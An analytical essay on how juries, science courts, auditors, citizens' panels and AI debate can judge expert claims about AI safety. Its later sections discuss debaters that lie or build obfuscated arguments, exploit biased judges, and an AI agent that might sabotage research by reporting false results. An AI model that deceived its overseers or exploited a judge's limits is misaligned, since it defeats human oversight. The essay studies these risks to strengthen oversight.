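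The criteria work much less well on Reed and Marsh. Both are active researchers in the right field, neither has a history of dishonesty, and no academy has reported on the chatbot. A panel may well hear from a retired physicist who has never tested a language model, or a consultant who keeps citing a result that others have publicly discredited, and Anderson's method would help the panel exclude them. But it doesn't help the panel choose between two honest specialists who disagree about something their field hasn't settled, which is the case Brewer had in mind.

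Anderson's criteria are also hard to apply in practice, because they depend on scientists criticising each other in public, and much of the evidence about a commercial AI system is confidential. If Reed's test data never left the company, the fact that nobody has refuted the results gives little reason to trust them.

### Cheng's consensus rule

Cheng would have jurors decide whether the relevant scientists believe that a chemical causes a disease, rather than whether it does. If the scientists believe it, the jurors would have to treat it as established. Each side could still call experts, but the experts would report what scientists in their field believe, and the jurors would decide which report was accurate. Cheng believes that this takes no scientific training. The rule would apply only to facts, so the jury would still decide whether a company had been negligent or should have done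 more testing.

Cheng's argument for deference is partly statistical. Litigants tend to pick experts with extreme views, so hearing one from each side tells jurors little about what most of the field thinks. The field's overall view is closer to an average of many opinions, so it is more likely to be right than any one witness. Goldman's calculation shows that this reasoning fails when experts all share an error, because averaging only cancels out errors that differ from expert to expert.

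Cheng's rule does not require a consensus. Under the older *Frye* test, from a 1923 lie-detector case, judges exclude evidence that the field does not generally accept, which often leaves a plaintiff with nothing to present. Under Cheng's rule, if there is no consensus, the jury decides the question as it does now. This does not trouble Cheng, because when experts are divided "the legal system cannot do much better than a coin flip anyway". If the field has split into established schools of thought, the jury should adopt one school's view and not develop its own theory.

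So the rule will often not help jurors when a field is young and divided. Perhaps a dozen people have tested the night-time chatbot, and they disagree. Cheng suggests that courts might delay some decisions until experts agree more, but by then the developer may have replaced the chatbot with a new model that needs new tests.

The rule could still help where experts agree about what they don't know, as they may about the "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a court accepted that gap as the field's view, jurors could not treat Reed's 0.2 percent as a dependable forecast. Marsh's claim would have no consensus behind it either, so the outcome could depend on which side had the burden of proof. The patients' group would have it in a lawsuit, but the developer would have it if it needed approval for a safety case.

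Jurors would also have to decide who counts as part of the field. Dillon describes the same problem under *Frye*, where lawyers argue over "whose noses are to be counted". Suppose 160 of the 200 people who build and test medical chatbots think two-minute tests are adequate, and 200 of 600 outside researchers in medicine and computer science agree. Support is then 80 percent among the insiders and 45 percent among all 800 people. The developer's lawyers would define the field as the 200 insiders, and a juror would need to know something about the subject to explain why that was wrong.

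Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, call Cheng's proposal one of the most constructive critiques of the current system, but list a "battle of the experts on consensus" among its difficulties. In a separate article, Evans proposes that judges use Cheng's reasoning at a pretrial hearing to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony should get. Unlike jurors, judges would at least have to explain how they defined the field.

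### Juries of experts

A court could also avoid Hand's paradox by choosing jurors who already have the expertise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, argues for this in The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation* (2023). He relies on a 1980 decision in which a federal appeals court held that due process "guarantees a comprehending factfinder", so a party may lose the right to a jury when a case is too complex for jurors to decide rationally. Few courts have followed that decision. Frazier thinks suits over generative AI would meet its test because they are likely to be long, raise hard questions such as why models state falsehoods, and involve issues that all depend on how the same model works.

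Expert juries have a long history. In 1394, a jury that included cooks and fishmongers tried a defendant accused of selling bad food, and booksellers and printers sat on the jury in a libel trial in 1663. Louisiana used juries of merchants until 1846. Delaware still allows something similar under a 1987 statute, which lets a judge order a "special jury" in a complex civil case if either party asks for one. The provision that Frazier quotes contains no requirement about what the jurors must know.

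Qualified jurors would be harder to find for AI than for fish. Fishmongers handled fish every day and soon learned when they had misjudged one. To judge between Reed and Marsh, jurors would need to know about both medicine and how language models are tested. Many people who understand the testing are employed by the developer, its competitors or its critics, so the lawyers would object to them.

Expert jurors would also arrive with opinions. Goldman points out that experts assess each other partly by checking claims against their own beliefs about the subject. This lets them catch errors a lay juror would miss, but it also means a jury of engineers who all use two-minute tests would probably find Reed's tests normal.

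### Auditors

Independent auditors could do the expert work before a panel meets. In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously check leading developers' claims about safety and security. They argue that publishing more is not enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information confidential and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. The panel would get the auditors' conclusions and reasoning, along with a statement of how much confidence the conclusions deserve.

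Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of confidence. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for the industry, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Because the two highest levels are not yet feasible, a panel that defers to an auditor is, for now, also partly deferring to the company.

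Auditing could still give the panel what it lacked in the chatbot case, an opinion independent of Reed's. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and not just check a company's figures. An auditor who ran hour-long conversations would provide new evidence whichever expert was right. But a company can change its system at any time, so an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

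Large companies are about to try a version of this. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors have a reason not to upset the companies that hire them. To limit this problem, Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some contributors to the paper work at organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they also have an interest in the demand for audits.

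### Who chooses and checks the experts

Someone still has to choose the auditors and check whether they are competent. Brundage and colleagues would give part of this job to a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", which could withdraw accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. But the officials who approve the standards may be no more expert than a jury, so Brewer's problem of an endless chain of credentials seems to remain despite the extra layers of oversight.

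The chain is less of a problem here than in a courtroom, because the questions get easier. Officials who oversee auditors can ask who pays the auditor, whether a company can dismiss one after a bad report, and how often systems that passed an audit went on to cause harm. They do not have to decide whether a two-minute test predicts what happens after an hour, and they have years to answer their questions rather than the weeks a jury has.

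The overseer could even create a track record that lay people can understand. Suppose it hid twenty known faults in a set of test systems and asked two auditors to look for them. If one found seventeen and the other found six, lay people could choose between them without technical training. The result would be weaker evidence of how well the auditors find kinds of faults the overseer had not thought to plant, which may be the most dangerous.

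Even a very good auditor has no special knowledge of whether being able to get medical advice at three in the morning justifies one dangerous answer in 500 conversations.

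## The view that facts and acceptable risk should be judged by separate bodies

Because technical training doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept, one response is to have scientists rule on the facts and a body that represents the public use that ruling to decide whether the risk is worth taking. The best-known plan for the scientific half is the science court, a public hearing in which scientists on opposing sides cross-examine each other before scientist judges, who rule only on the facts. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed it in 1967, and the US government came close to trying it in 1976.

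### How a science court would work

Kantrowitz was concerned with "mixed decisions", in which a government must make a political or moral choice that depends on unsettled science. Governments usually consult a committee of scientific advisers. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) explains that Kantrowitz distrusted these committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific question from the political and moral ones, stop the people who argued a case from judging it, and publish the result. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished people to act as judges to his proposal.

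A White House task force, with Kantrowitz as chair, worked out the details in 1976. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The organisers take a current policy dispute and pick out the factual questions in it.
2. The court invites interested groups to argue each side, and chooses among them much as a government chooses contractors.
3. Each side's advocates put their case as a list of factual statements. The other side accepts or challenges each one.
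4. The advocates argue about the challenged statements in front of the judges and cross-examine each other to expose weaknesses.
5. The judges publish an opinion. It lists the statements nobody contested, the contested statements with the judges' findings, and the questions on which they had no basis for a finding.

In the dispute over the night-time medical chatbot, Dr. Reed's side would state that the chatbot gave four dangerous answers in 2,000 two-minute conversations, and that dangerous answers will be rare among real patients. Dr. Marsh's side would accept the first statement and challenge the second. If nobody had tested longer conversations, the judges could say they were unable to make a finding. A civil jury in the same position would have to apply the burden of proof and find for one side.

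The science court's judges would rule only on facts. Kantrowitz explained in *Science Court Experiment* (1977) that the court would not recommend public action, and that its findings would help nonscientists make informed decisions. He thought that scientific advisers in Washington let their moral and political motives influence their advice, and that people used science as a "smokescreen" for other reasons. Judges limited to facts would have less opportunity to do either.

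The judges would come from fields close to the disputed one, because Kantrowitz expected specialists in the field itself to have opinions already. Richard Talbott, a critic of the plan, thought the very idea of neutral experts was contradictory, since anyone competent to understand the dispute had probably formed firm views on it. Choosing judges from neighbouring fields reduces bias but gives up some knowledge. If the question were whether a model would help someone break into a hospital's network, a statistician on the court could spot a small sample or a missing control group, but might not know whether the simulated attack resembled a real one. Learned Hand's paradox remains in a milder form, because these judges would also have to choose between experts who knew more than they did.

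### Whether anyone can separate facts from values

The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter usually involves political and value judgements. For example, a science court on a nuclear plant might rule on the chance of a meltdown and never consider whether the region needs the electricity. Casper also thought that separating the facts from these judgements was undesirable even if possible, because the facts in such disputes matter only when people consider what else is at stake. He believed that if the public took part early enough, nobody would need scientist judges.

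The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could find impartial judges. She also worried that people would forget the judges' caveats and treat the court's findings as more definite than intended. Other critics complained that cross-examination rewards winning more than accuracy, which is also an objection to jury trials and to debate between AI models.

Casper's objection would apply if a developer claimed that a new model "gives no meaningful help to an attacker". Suppose researchers ask 120 untrained people to attempt a harmless imitation of a cyberattack. Sixty can use the model and the internet, and the other sixty only the internet. Nine people with the model succeed (15 percent), compared with six without it (10 percent).

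A science court could confirm these figures and find that, with such small groups, the model's true effect might be anything from 7 percentage points fewer successes to 17 points more, at 95 percent confidence. But it could not decide whether a five-point increase is "meaningful" without making a value judgement. Five points may not matter much if the attackers want to deface a shop's website, but if a thousand people tried to shut down hospitals, there would be fifty more successful attacks.

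The choice of comparison also involves values. If the second group had used an older AI model and 14 percent had succeeded, the new model would appear to raise the success rate by only one percentage point. The developer might prefer this comparison because it counts only the risk the new model adds, while a hospital might care more about the total risk.

A defender of the science court could reply that the claim is badly worded. A public body could first decide to tolerate an increase of up to five percentage points over what people can do with the internet alone. The judges could then rule on whether the model stays within that limit, which is a factual question. Here they would have to say that the trial was too small to tell. They could add that a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference would need nearly 700 people in each group.

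This reply keeps most of the separation but changes the order. Kantrowitz wanted the scientists to report first and the public's representatives to decide afterwards. Under this reply, the public body also has to act before the scientists, and it needs technical advice to set a sensible limit. The scientists would still make some value judgements, because deciding how sure they must be to make a finding means weighing the harm of wrongly clearing a model against the harm of wrongly condemning one. A public body could set that standard as well, but it could hardly make every choice in the design of a test, such as how skilled the attackers should be and how long they should have.

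The task force's plan to list the questions left without a finding partly answers Nelkin's worry, because it makes the uncertainty public. But after the 120-person trial, the developer could truthfully announce that a court of scientists had not found the model to exceed the limit. The public body would have to understand the evidence well enough to see that the model might still exceed it.

### Attempts to use the procedure

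Both presidential candidates endorsed the principle of a science court in 1976, and 28 scientific organisations supported a test by January 1977. Minnesota's governor then suggested using the procedure in a dispute over a high-voltage power line in the west of the state. A mediator opened negotiations between the utilities and the line's opponents, but they never agreed to a hearing, and the attempt had failed by the spring of 1978.

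Critics said the Minnesota dispute proved the idea would never work. Supporters replied that the dispute was too far advanced by the time anyone suggested a court. No judges heard any evidence, so we can't tell from the episode how well they would have ruled. But it does suggest that a court that needs both sides' consent may never meet, because a side that expects to lose on the facts, such as an AI developer with disappointing test results, has good reason to refuse.

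Kantrowitz counted two cases as successes, according to Jurs. In the first, the threat of a science court brought the parties together to discuss whether women under 50 should have routine breast x-rays, and professional societies then changed their recommendation. In the second, a federal energy agency used the procedure to evaluate fusion reactor designs. But the planned full-scale federal test never took place, because the Carter administration let the idea fade. Kantrowitz blamed politicians and scientists who did not want "an institution that might not be easy to control".

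The US Food and Drug Administration tried something similar with the artificial sweetener aspartame. In 1980 a public board of inquiry of three outside scientists heard evidence about whether aspartame could harm the brain. The board was not persuaded that it would cause brain damage, but thought the rat studies had not ruled out brain tumours and recommended against approval until further research was done. In 1981 the agency's new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, interpreted the tumour evidence differently and approved aspartame.

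Unlike Kantrowitz's judges, the aspartame board advised on the decision as well as the facts. This was hard to avoid because the law required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, and scientists can't determine from data alone how much certainty is reasonable. Hayes disputed the board's reading of the studies, but an outsider would have struggled to tell how much of the disagreement was about the rat data and how much was about the certainty required. The case also exposes a weakness in any split between scientists and decision-makers, because the scientists' factual findings are only advice if the decision-maker can reopen them.

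Later proposals would bring the procedure closer to the courts. In the late 1980s, Troyen Brennan suggested an expert panel on hazardous substances that would supplement ordinary lawsuits. A similar panel could tell the judge in the San Francisco suit what researchers know about controlling advanced AI, but the judge would still decide whether to stop the companies. Jurs wants Congress to go further and create a specialised federal court for complex science and technology cases. According to *Redesigning the Science Court* (2014), litigants perceived a redesigned science court as more accurate and more legitimate. That perception could make them more willing to use one, but it doesn't show that the court would be right more often.

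### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In the summer of 1976, while Kantrowitz's task force was preparing its plan, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents to judge a scientific dispute. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. It would be a P3 laboratory, the second-highest of the four containment levels set by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Some of Harvard's own biologists thought the laboratory would be unsafe. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the research, which it later extended, and created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to assess the danger to public health.

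James Sullivan, the city manager of Cambridge, told the council why he had not chosen a panel of biologists and geneticists (City of Cambridge, 1976). Scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he thought it would be "extremely difficult" to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. The same problem led Kantrowitz to look for judges in neighbouring sciences. Sullivan also decided against mixing supporters and opponents of the research with neutral citizens, because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

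Sullivan's appointees included a former mayor, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, a nun from a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse and two physicians, one a specialist in infectious diseases. Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University with ties to the left-wing group Science for the People, also served. Accounts of the board's size vary from seven to nine members. According to Cambridge Day (2026), none of them had experience in biology research. The board still differed from a typical jury, because Sullivan picked the members himself and the infectious disease specialist had relevant knowledge about whether an escaped microbe could make people ill.

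The board also had far more time than most juries. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Edward Cheng thought ten hours too short for jurors to learn to judge research, and the board spent ten times as long. Its members cross-examined experts for and against the research, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the dispute. Unlike jurors, who have to rely on what the lawyers give them, they could also hire scientific consultants, with Sullivan's approval, and request laboratory plans and reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT.

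Scheffler describes the board as a "citizens' court" that wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". The board unanimously recommended that research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with additional safeguards. In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council passed an ordinance that included the board's guidelines, banned research that needed P4 containment, and set up a city committee to oversee the universities.

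As one safeguard, the board wanted all experiments in P3 laboratories to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory, an idea that Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, reported came from a University of Michigan study. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who chaired the board, explained that officials might later allow some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories, and that the rule would add protection "at not much trouble to the researcher". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the precautions would have been enough for P4 experiments.

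The members had found an existing safety measure in the technical literature and given a sensible reason for using it. Their reason combined a prediction about future rules with a judgement that a little more safety was worth a little inconvenience. Kantrowitz's judges could have assessed how well the weakened bacteria survive, but they could not have recommended the rule. The board excluded some questions of value, since it considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its task. But it judged the evidence and the acceptable risk together and insisted that scientists alone should not weigh risks and benefits.

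### Whether the Cambridge board got it right

People on both sides praised the board at the time. Meselson was impressed despite his reservation, and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, credited the members with "sober judgement". Wald's praise is more telling because the board had decided against him.

The outcome also supports the decision to let the research continue. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research in the fifty years since, in Cambridge or anywhere else. This is weak evidence about whether the extra safeguards helped, since places without them seem to have been just as safe. It also doesn't prove that the board weighed the evidence well, because Cambridge Day says the scientists who favoured the research had the better data and the more polished argument. A board persuaded only by polish would have made the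 same decision.

The board's standard of proof is also hard to reconcile with its conclusion. *One city's concern*, a newspaper article from February 1977, reported that the members thought neither the risks nor the advantages of the experiments were properly known. If the board had taken "beyond all reasonable doubt" literally, it would have had to recommend a ban. The verdict makes more sense if the board was asking whether the containment was good enough to make the unknown hazards tolerable. AI companies make a similar argument when they admit that a model may behave badly but say that their safeguards will prevent serious harm.

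George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. Jurors missed a similar gap in Richard Lempert's asbestos trial. The Cambridge board had more time and could call its own witnesses, but if Church is right, neither its members nor the scientists who testified did much to address misuse.

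Some scientists resented Cambridge's rules at first, including David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, who complained that they prohibited experiments the NIH allowed. Later assessments have concentrated on the economic effects. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment and anchored the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. Scheffler found support for this in the internal documents of Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, whose staff preferred Cambridge partly because "the battle […] has been fought" there. Another firm abandoned a site in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules and was considering a ban. Biogen co-founder Phillip Sharp says in GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that the settled guidelines removed a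 lot of uncertainty.

This is good evidence that a lay panel's decision can last and that an industry can operate under it, but it doesn't show that the decision was accurate, because companies can plan around a mistaken rule as long as it is stable. Harvard and MIT had also already made Cambridge attractive to biotechnology firms.

### Citizens' panels on AI

Citizens' panels on AI have mostly worked on values and policy. In 2023, the British campaign group Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI, in which randomly selected members of the public followed events around the government's AI Safety Summit and recommended how to govern AI. They did not judge whether any particular model was safe.

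*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels, where about 20 residents discussed an AI system that would share out electricity during a shortage. After hearing from expert witnesses and deliberating, the residents together produced a list of households that should have priority, a list of values, and conditions for enforcing those values. The system was hypothetical, so they had no test results to judge. Nobody asked them whether the software would reliably recognise the priority households.

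This division of labour is deliberate. Pop Stefanija and Heyman explain that organisers generally choose citizens' juries for questions that involve value judgements, have no clear right answer and are not solely technical. Earlier juries on AI considered subjects such as biometrics and whether to give up some accuracy for a system that can explain its decisions. A jury can discuss that trade-off using accuracy figures from experts, without checking how the experts got them. So although these juries often hear technical witnesses, their record offers little evidence about whether citizens can judge technical claims.

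Casper's objection also applies to citizens' juries. In Brussels, the researchers and a professional organiser agreed on the question, the scenario and the expert witnesses before the jury met. Pop Stefanija and Heyman acknowledge that the process narrowed the problems the jurors could raise. A jury asked to decide how an AI system should ration electricity may have little chance to argue that the city should ration it some other way.

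A citizens' jury could still be the public body that sets the limit on acceptable risk before a science court's scientists rule. It would have to set a limit the scientists can test, such as no more than five extra successful attacks in every hundred attempts. A list of values would not be exact enough, because scientists can't test whether a model is "responsible".

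## The view that AI debaters can make the evidence judgeable

Audits and science courts both leave a panel relying on human experts whose work it can't check. Debate between two AI systems is meant to get the right answer from advisers who know far more than the judge and may be lying. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed it as a way to train AI models. It is a form of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker systems supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A panel could also hold such a debate about whether to release a system.

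### The rules of the game

A debate goes like this:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most true and useful things.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by ignoring the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at the objection would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. The debaters never compare beaches or air fares, but if both are good at predicting which arguments would win, the line of argument they choose is evidence about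 all the ones they skipped.

The proposal depends on the assumption that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the judge can check, so an honest opponent can refute it by showing a single inconsistency. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption is true for a given subject and judge.

Debate also differs from a trial in that AI debaters choose their own answers, and may both give the same one, while a lawyer has to defend even a bad case. A debater can also win by exposing a single flaw, even if the opponent made several good points. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may find this unnatural and go on believing the points that sounded convincing.

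"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on a toy problem, with a computer program as the judge. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. This fell to 74.4 percent when the liar did not have to commit to a digit at the start. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, so a panel would need a similar guarantee that the documents it saw were genuine.

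### What a limited judge can settle in theory

Some of the optimism about debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take. With one adviser, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can settle any question that has a short proof, much as anyone can quickly check a finished sudoku that took hours to solve. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. But a claim that the first player can always win a certain board game may have no short proof, because the proof has to cover every possible reply.

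Irving and colleagues showed that if two advisers debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes many questions about who wins a game. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose a debater says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so the debater has to give a figure for each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The opponent can always find a false figure to follow if the original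 total is false, while an honest debater defending a true total can give true figures at every step.

Perfect play is a strong assumption, because the opponent has to know which half contains the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the original result could require an honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real computer could do. They designed debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can check. The judge in these proofs also never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and do not treat it as a prediction about people.

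### One transcript out of a thousand

Suppose a developer tells a panel that none of 1,000 test transcripts shows its medical chatbot behaving harmfully. At ten minutes each, a judge would need about 167 hours to read them all. If only one transcript is harmful, a judge who reads 50 at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it.

In a debate, an opposing AI model reads all 1,000 transcripts and points to number 417, in which the chatbot tells a patient to double a dose of heart medicine. The judge reads that transcript, and if it is harmful, the developer's claim is false regardless of what the other 999 contain.

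Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that this saving is very general. If ideal debaters can efficiently settle a question, they can do so with a judge whose reading grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. One side writes out all its work, the other points to one step, and the judge checks that step. It takes ten binary digits to pick out one transcript in 1,000 and twenty for one in a million, so a record a thousand times longer adds little to the judge's work.

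If the opponent finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the opponent may have missed a harmful transcript or there may be none. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the set contains one, and that the opponent would find it 90 percent of the time. The opponent's failure then lowers the chance to about 9 percent. But if the opponent would find it only half the time, the chance is still 33 percent. A panel therefore needs to know how good the opponent is. The organisers could test this by planting harmful transcripts in other sets, just as an overseer could plant faults to test auditors.

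### A claim that no single transcript can settle

Now suppose the developer claims that the chatbot takes older patients as seriously as younger ones. Half of the 1,000 transcripts are of conversations with patients over 65. The chatbot advised 310 of the 500 younger patients to see a doctor, but only 275 of the 500 older ones.

A debate can confirm these totals by repeatedly splitting the transcripts in half, as with the primes. But no single transcript shows whether the chatbot is biased or whether the older patients in the test had milder complaints. The opponent can show the judge a dismissive reply to a 70-year-old with chest pain, and the developer can answer with a careful reply to an 80-year-old. Neither example helps the judge much, because each side picked its example from hundreds.

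Irving and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They suggested that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works if the pieces of evidence combine in a simple way, such as addition, but they were not sure it would work in general. They also suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only if the other side has overstated it.

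Accurate confidence levels for individual tests may still mislead a judge about the combined evidence. Suppose the developer has three tests, each with a one in ten chance of wrongly indicating that the system is safe. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. If they all use the same simulated patients and the simulation is unrealistic, that chance could be as high as one in ten. The developer can describe each test truthfully in both cases, so the opponent would have to challenge the way the developer combined them. The judge would then have to decide how much the tests have in common, which takes knowledge a lay judge lacks.

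*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that researchers could combine correct findings into overconfident safety assessments. According to a post of the same title, existing methods such as debate may not prevent this, because they have no good way to add up related pieces of evidence. Debate therefore looks more useful for checking particular claims in a safety case than for deciding whether the whole case is convincing.

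### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a more basic problem, which they discovered by having people play the debaters. A dishonest debater can often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can prove that a number like this is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing roughly how large the factors are, and encryption systems rely on the factors being very hard to find. The honest debater can only guess which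 half to challenge, and after 20 rounds has about one chance in a million of having guessed right every time. The splitting method worked for counting primes only because the opponent could tell which half was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. They had more trouble with physics questions. A dishonest debater could pick a supporting claim that would be true if the wrong answer were right, and that had about a 50 percent chance of being true anyway. After repeating this many times, the debater had plenty of false claims to build on, and nobody knew which claims were false. Honest arguments were also long, and one had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. In both cases the judge saw a complicated argument that one debater said was probably sound and the other said probably contained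 a mistake somewhere.

Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident of many more claims than they can prove step by step to a layperson, because much of their confidence comes from experience. An engineer who has tested forty chatbots may correctly predict that a new one will fail but still not find the mistake in the developer's 200-step argument that it won't. If only one step is wrong, a judge who checks five at random has a 2.5 percent chance of picking it.

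### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply to this problem is a new set of rules under which a debater gains nothing by hiding a flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which one AI model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. A second model, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, without having to work out which is false. The prover then chooses one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The models repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something a person can judge directly. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it is right about the direction, and loses points if it is wrong.

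Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks a step and argues that 99 percent is too low, it gains 0.01 points 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.99 points the other time, for an average gain of zero. The estimator can still reject the conclusion, because its probabilities imply one false step on average. Under the older rules, the honest side lost if it could not find the flaw, whereas now the prover loses if it can't show that the estimator's probabilities are too low.

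The drawback is that an estimator can also cast doubt on a good argument. If all 100 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, an estimator can give each step a 99 percent chance of being true and say the conclusion is probably false. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover can't gain much by challenging it.

The method therefore needs stable arguments, in which small errors about the parts cause only small errors about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. In their example, two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. For the chain of 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100.

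This could be a problem for safety cases. If a developer argued that its model lacked each of forty dangerous abilities, the conclusion would depend on all forty claims and ρ would be 40. The number of debates needed before training has much effect grows with a power of ρ, so an argument with two levels of smaller claims would need roughly 100 times as many debates when ρ is 40 as when it is 4. The procedure also rejects even a true claim if the prover has no stable argument for it. This is the safer kind of mistake, but it could keep a harmless system off the market.

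So far, the support for prover-estimator debate is mathematical. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and corrected. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, says that nobody has tested the method in practice and calls for a trial with human participants.

### Judges who keep making the same mistake

Better rules for the debaters do not help much if the judge is biased. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow an argument and change their mind will reach better answers than they could alone, but debaters will learn to exploit a judge who is easily taken in, and the answers may get worse. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and they did not know whether most people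 are above it.

In an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout chose the expert who was lying because they had misunderstood the question. The honest expert could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but did not know about it. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions, much as Arizona lets jurors submit questions to witnesses.

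Irving and Askell called for social scientists because machine-learning researchers are not trained to study how people reason. They wanted to know how well people judge debates without training, whether practice helps, and whether people who judge debates on one subject well also judge others well. They hoped to find "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who outperform many professionals at predicting world events. Biased judging remains a concern. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that tricks such as needless jargon moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

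As a partial remedy, Irving (2025) suggests in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that the debater challenging a claim could overrule a small share of the human judge's answers, say 1 percent. The other debater would then win only with an argument that holds up even when that many answers are wrong.

This protects against a judge who is wrong about 1 percent of the questions that actually come up. But debaters may steer the judge towards strange questions that people rarely think about. If these all come from the 1 percent of ordinary questions that people get wrong, the judge could be wrong nearly every time. Researchers can see which questions the debaters ask, but often can't independently check whether the judge answered them correctly.

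### What the debate-based safety case assumes about judges

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to give correct answers. The safety case then makes four claims:

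- The agent has learned to play the debate game well.
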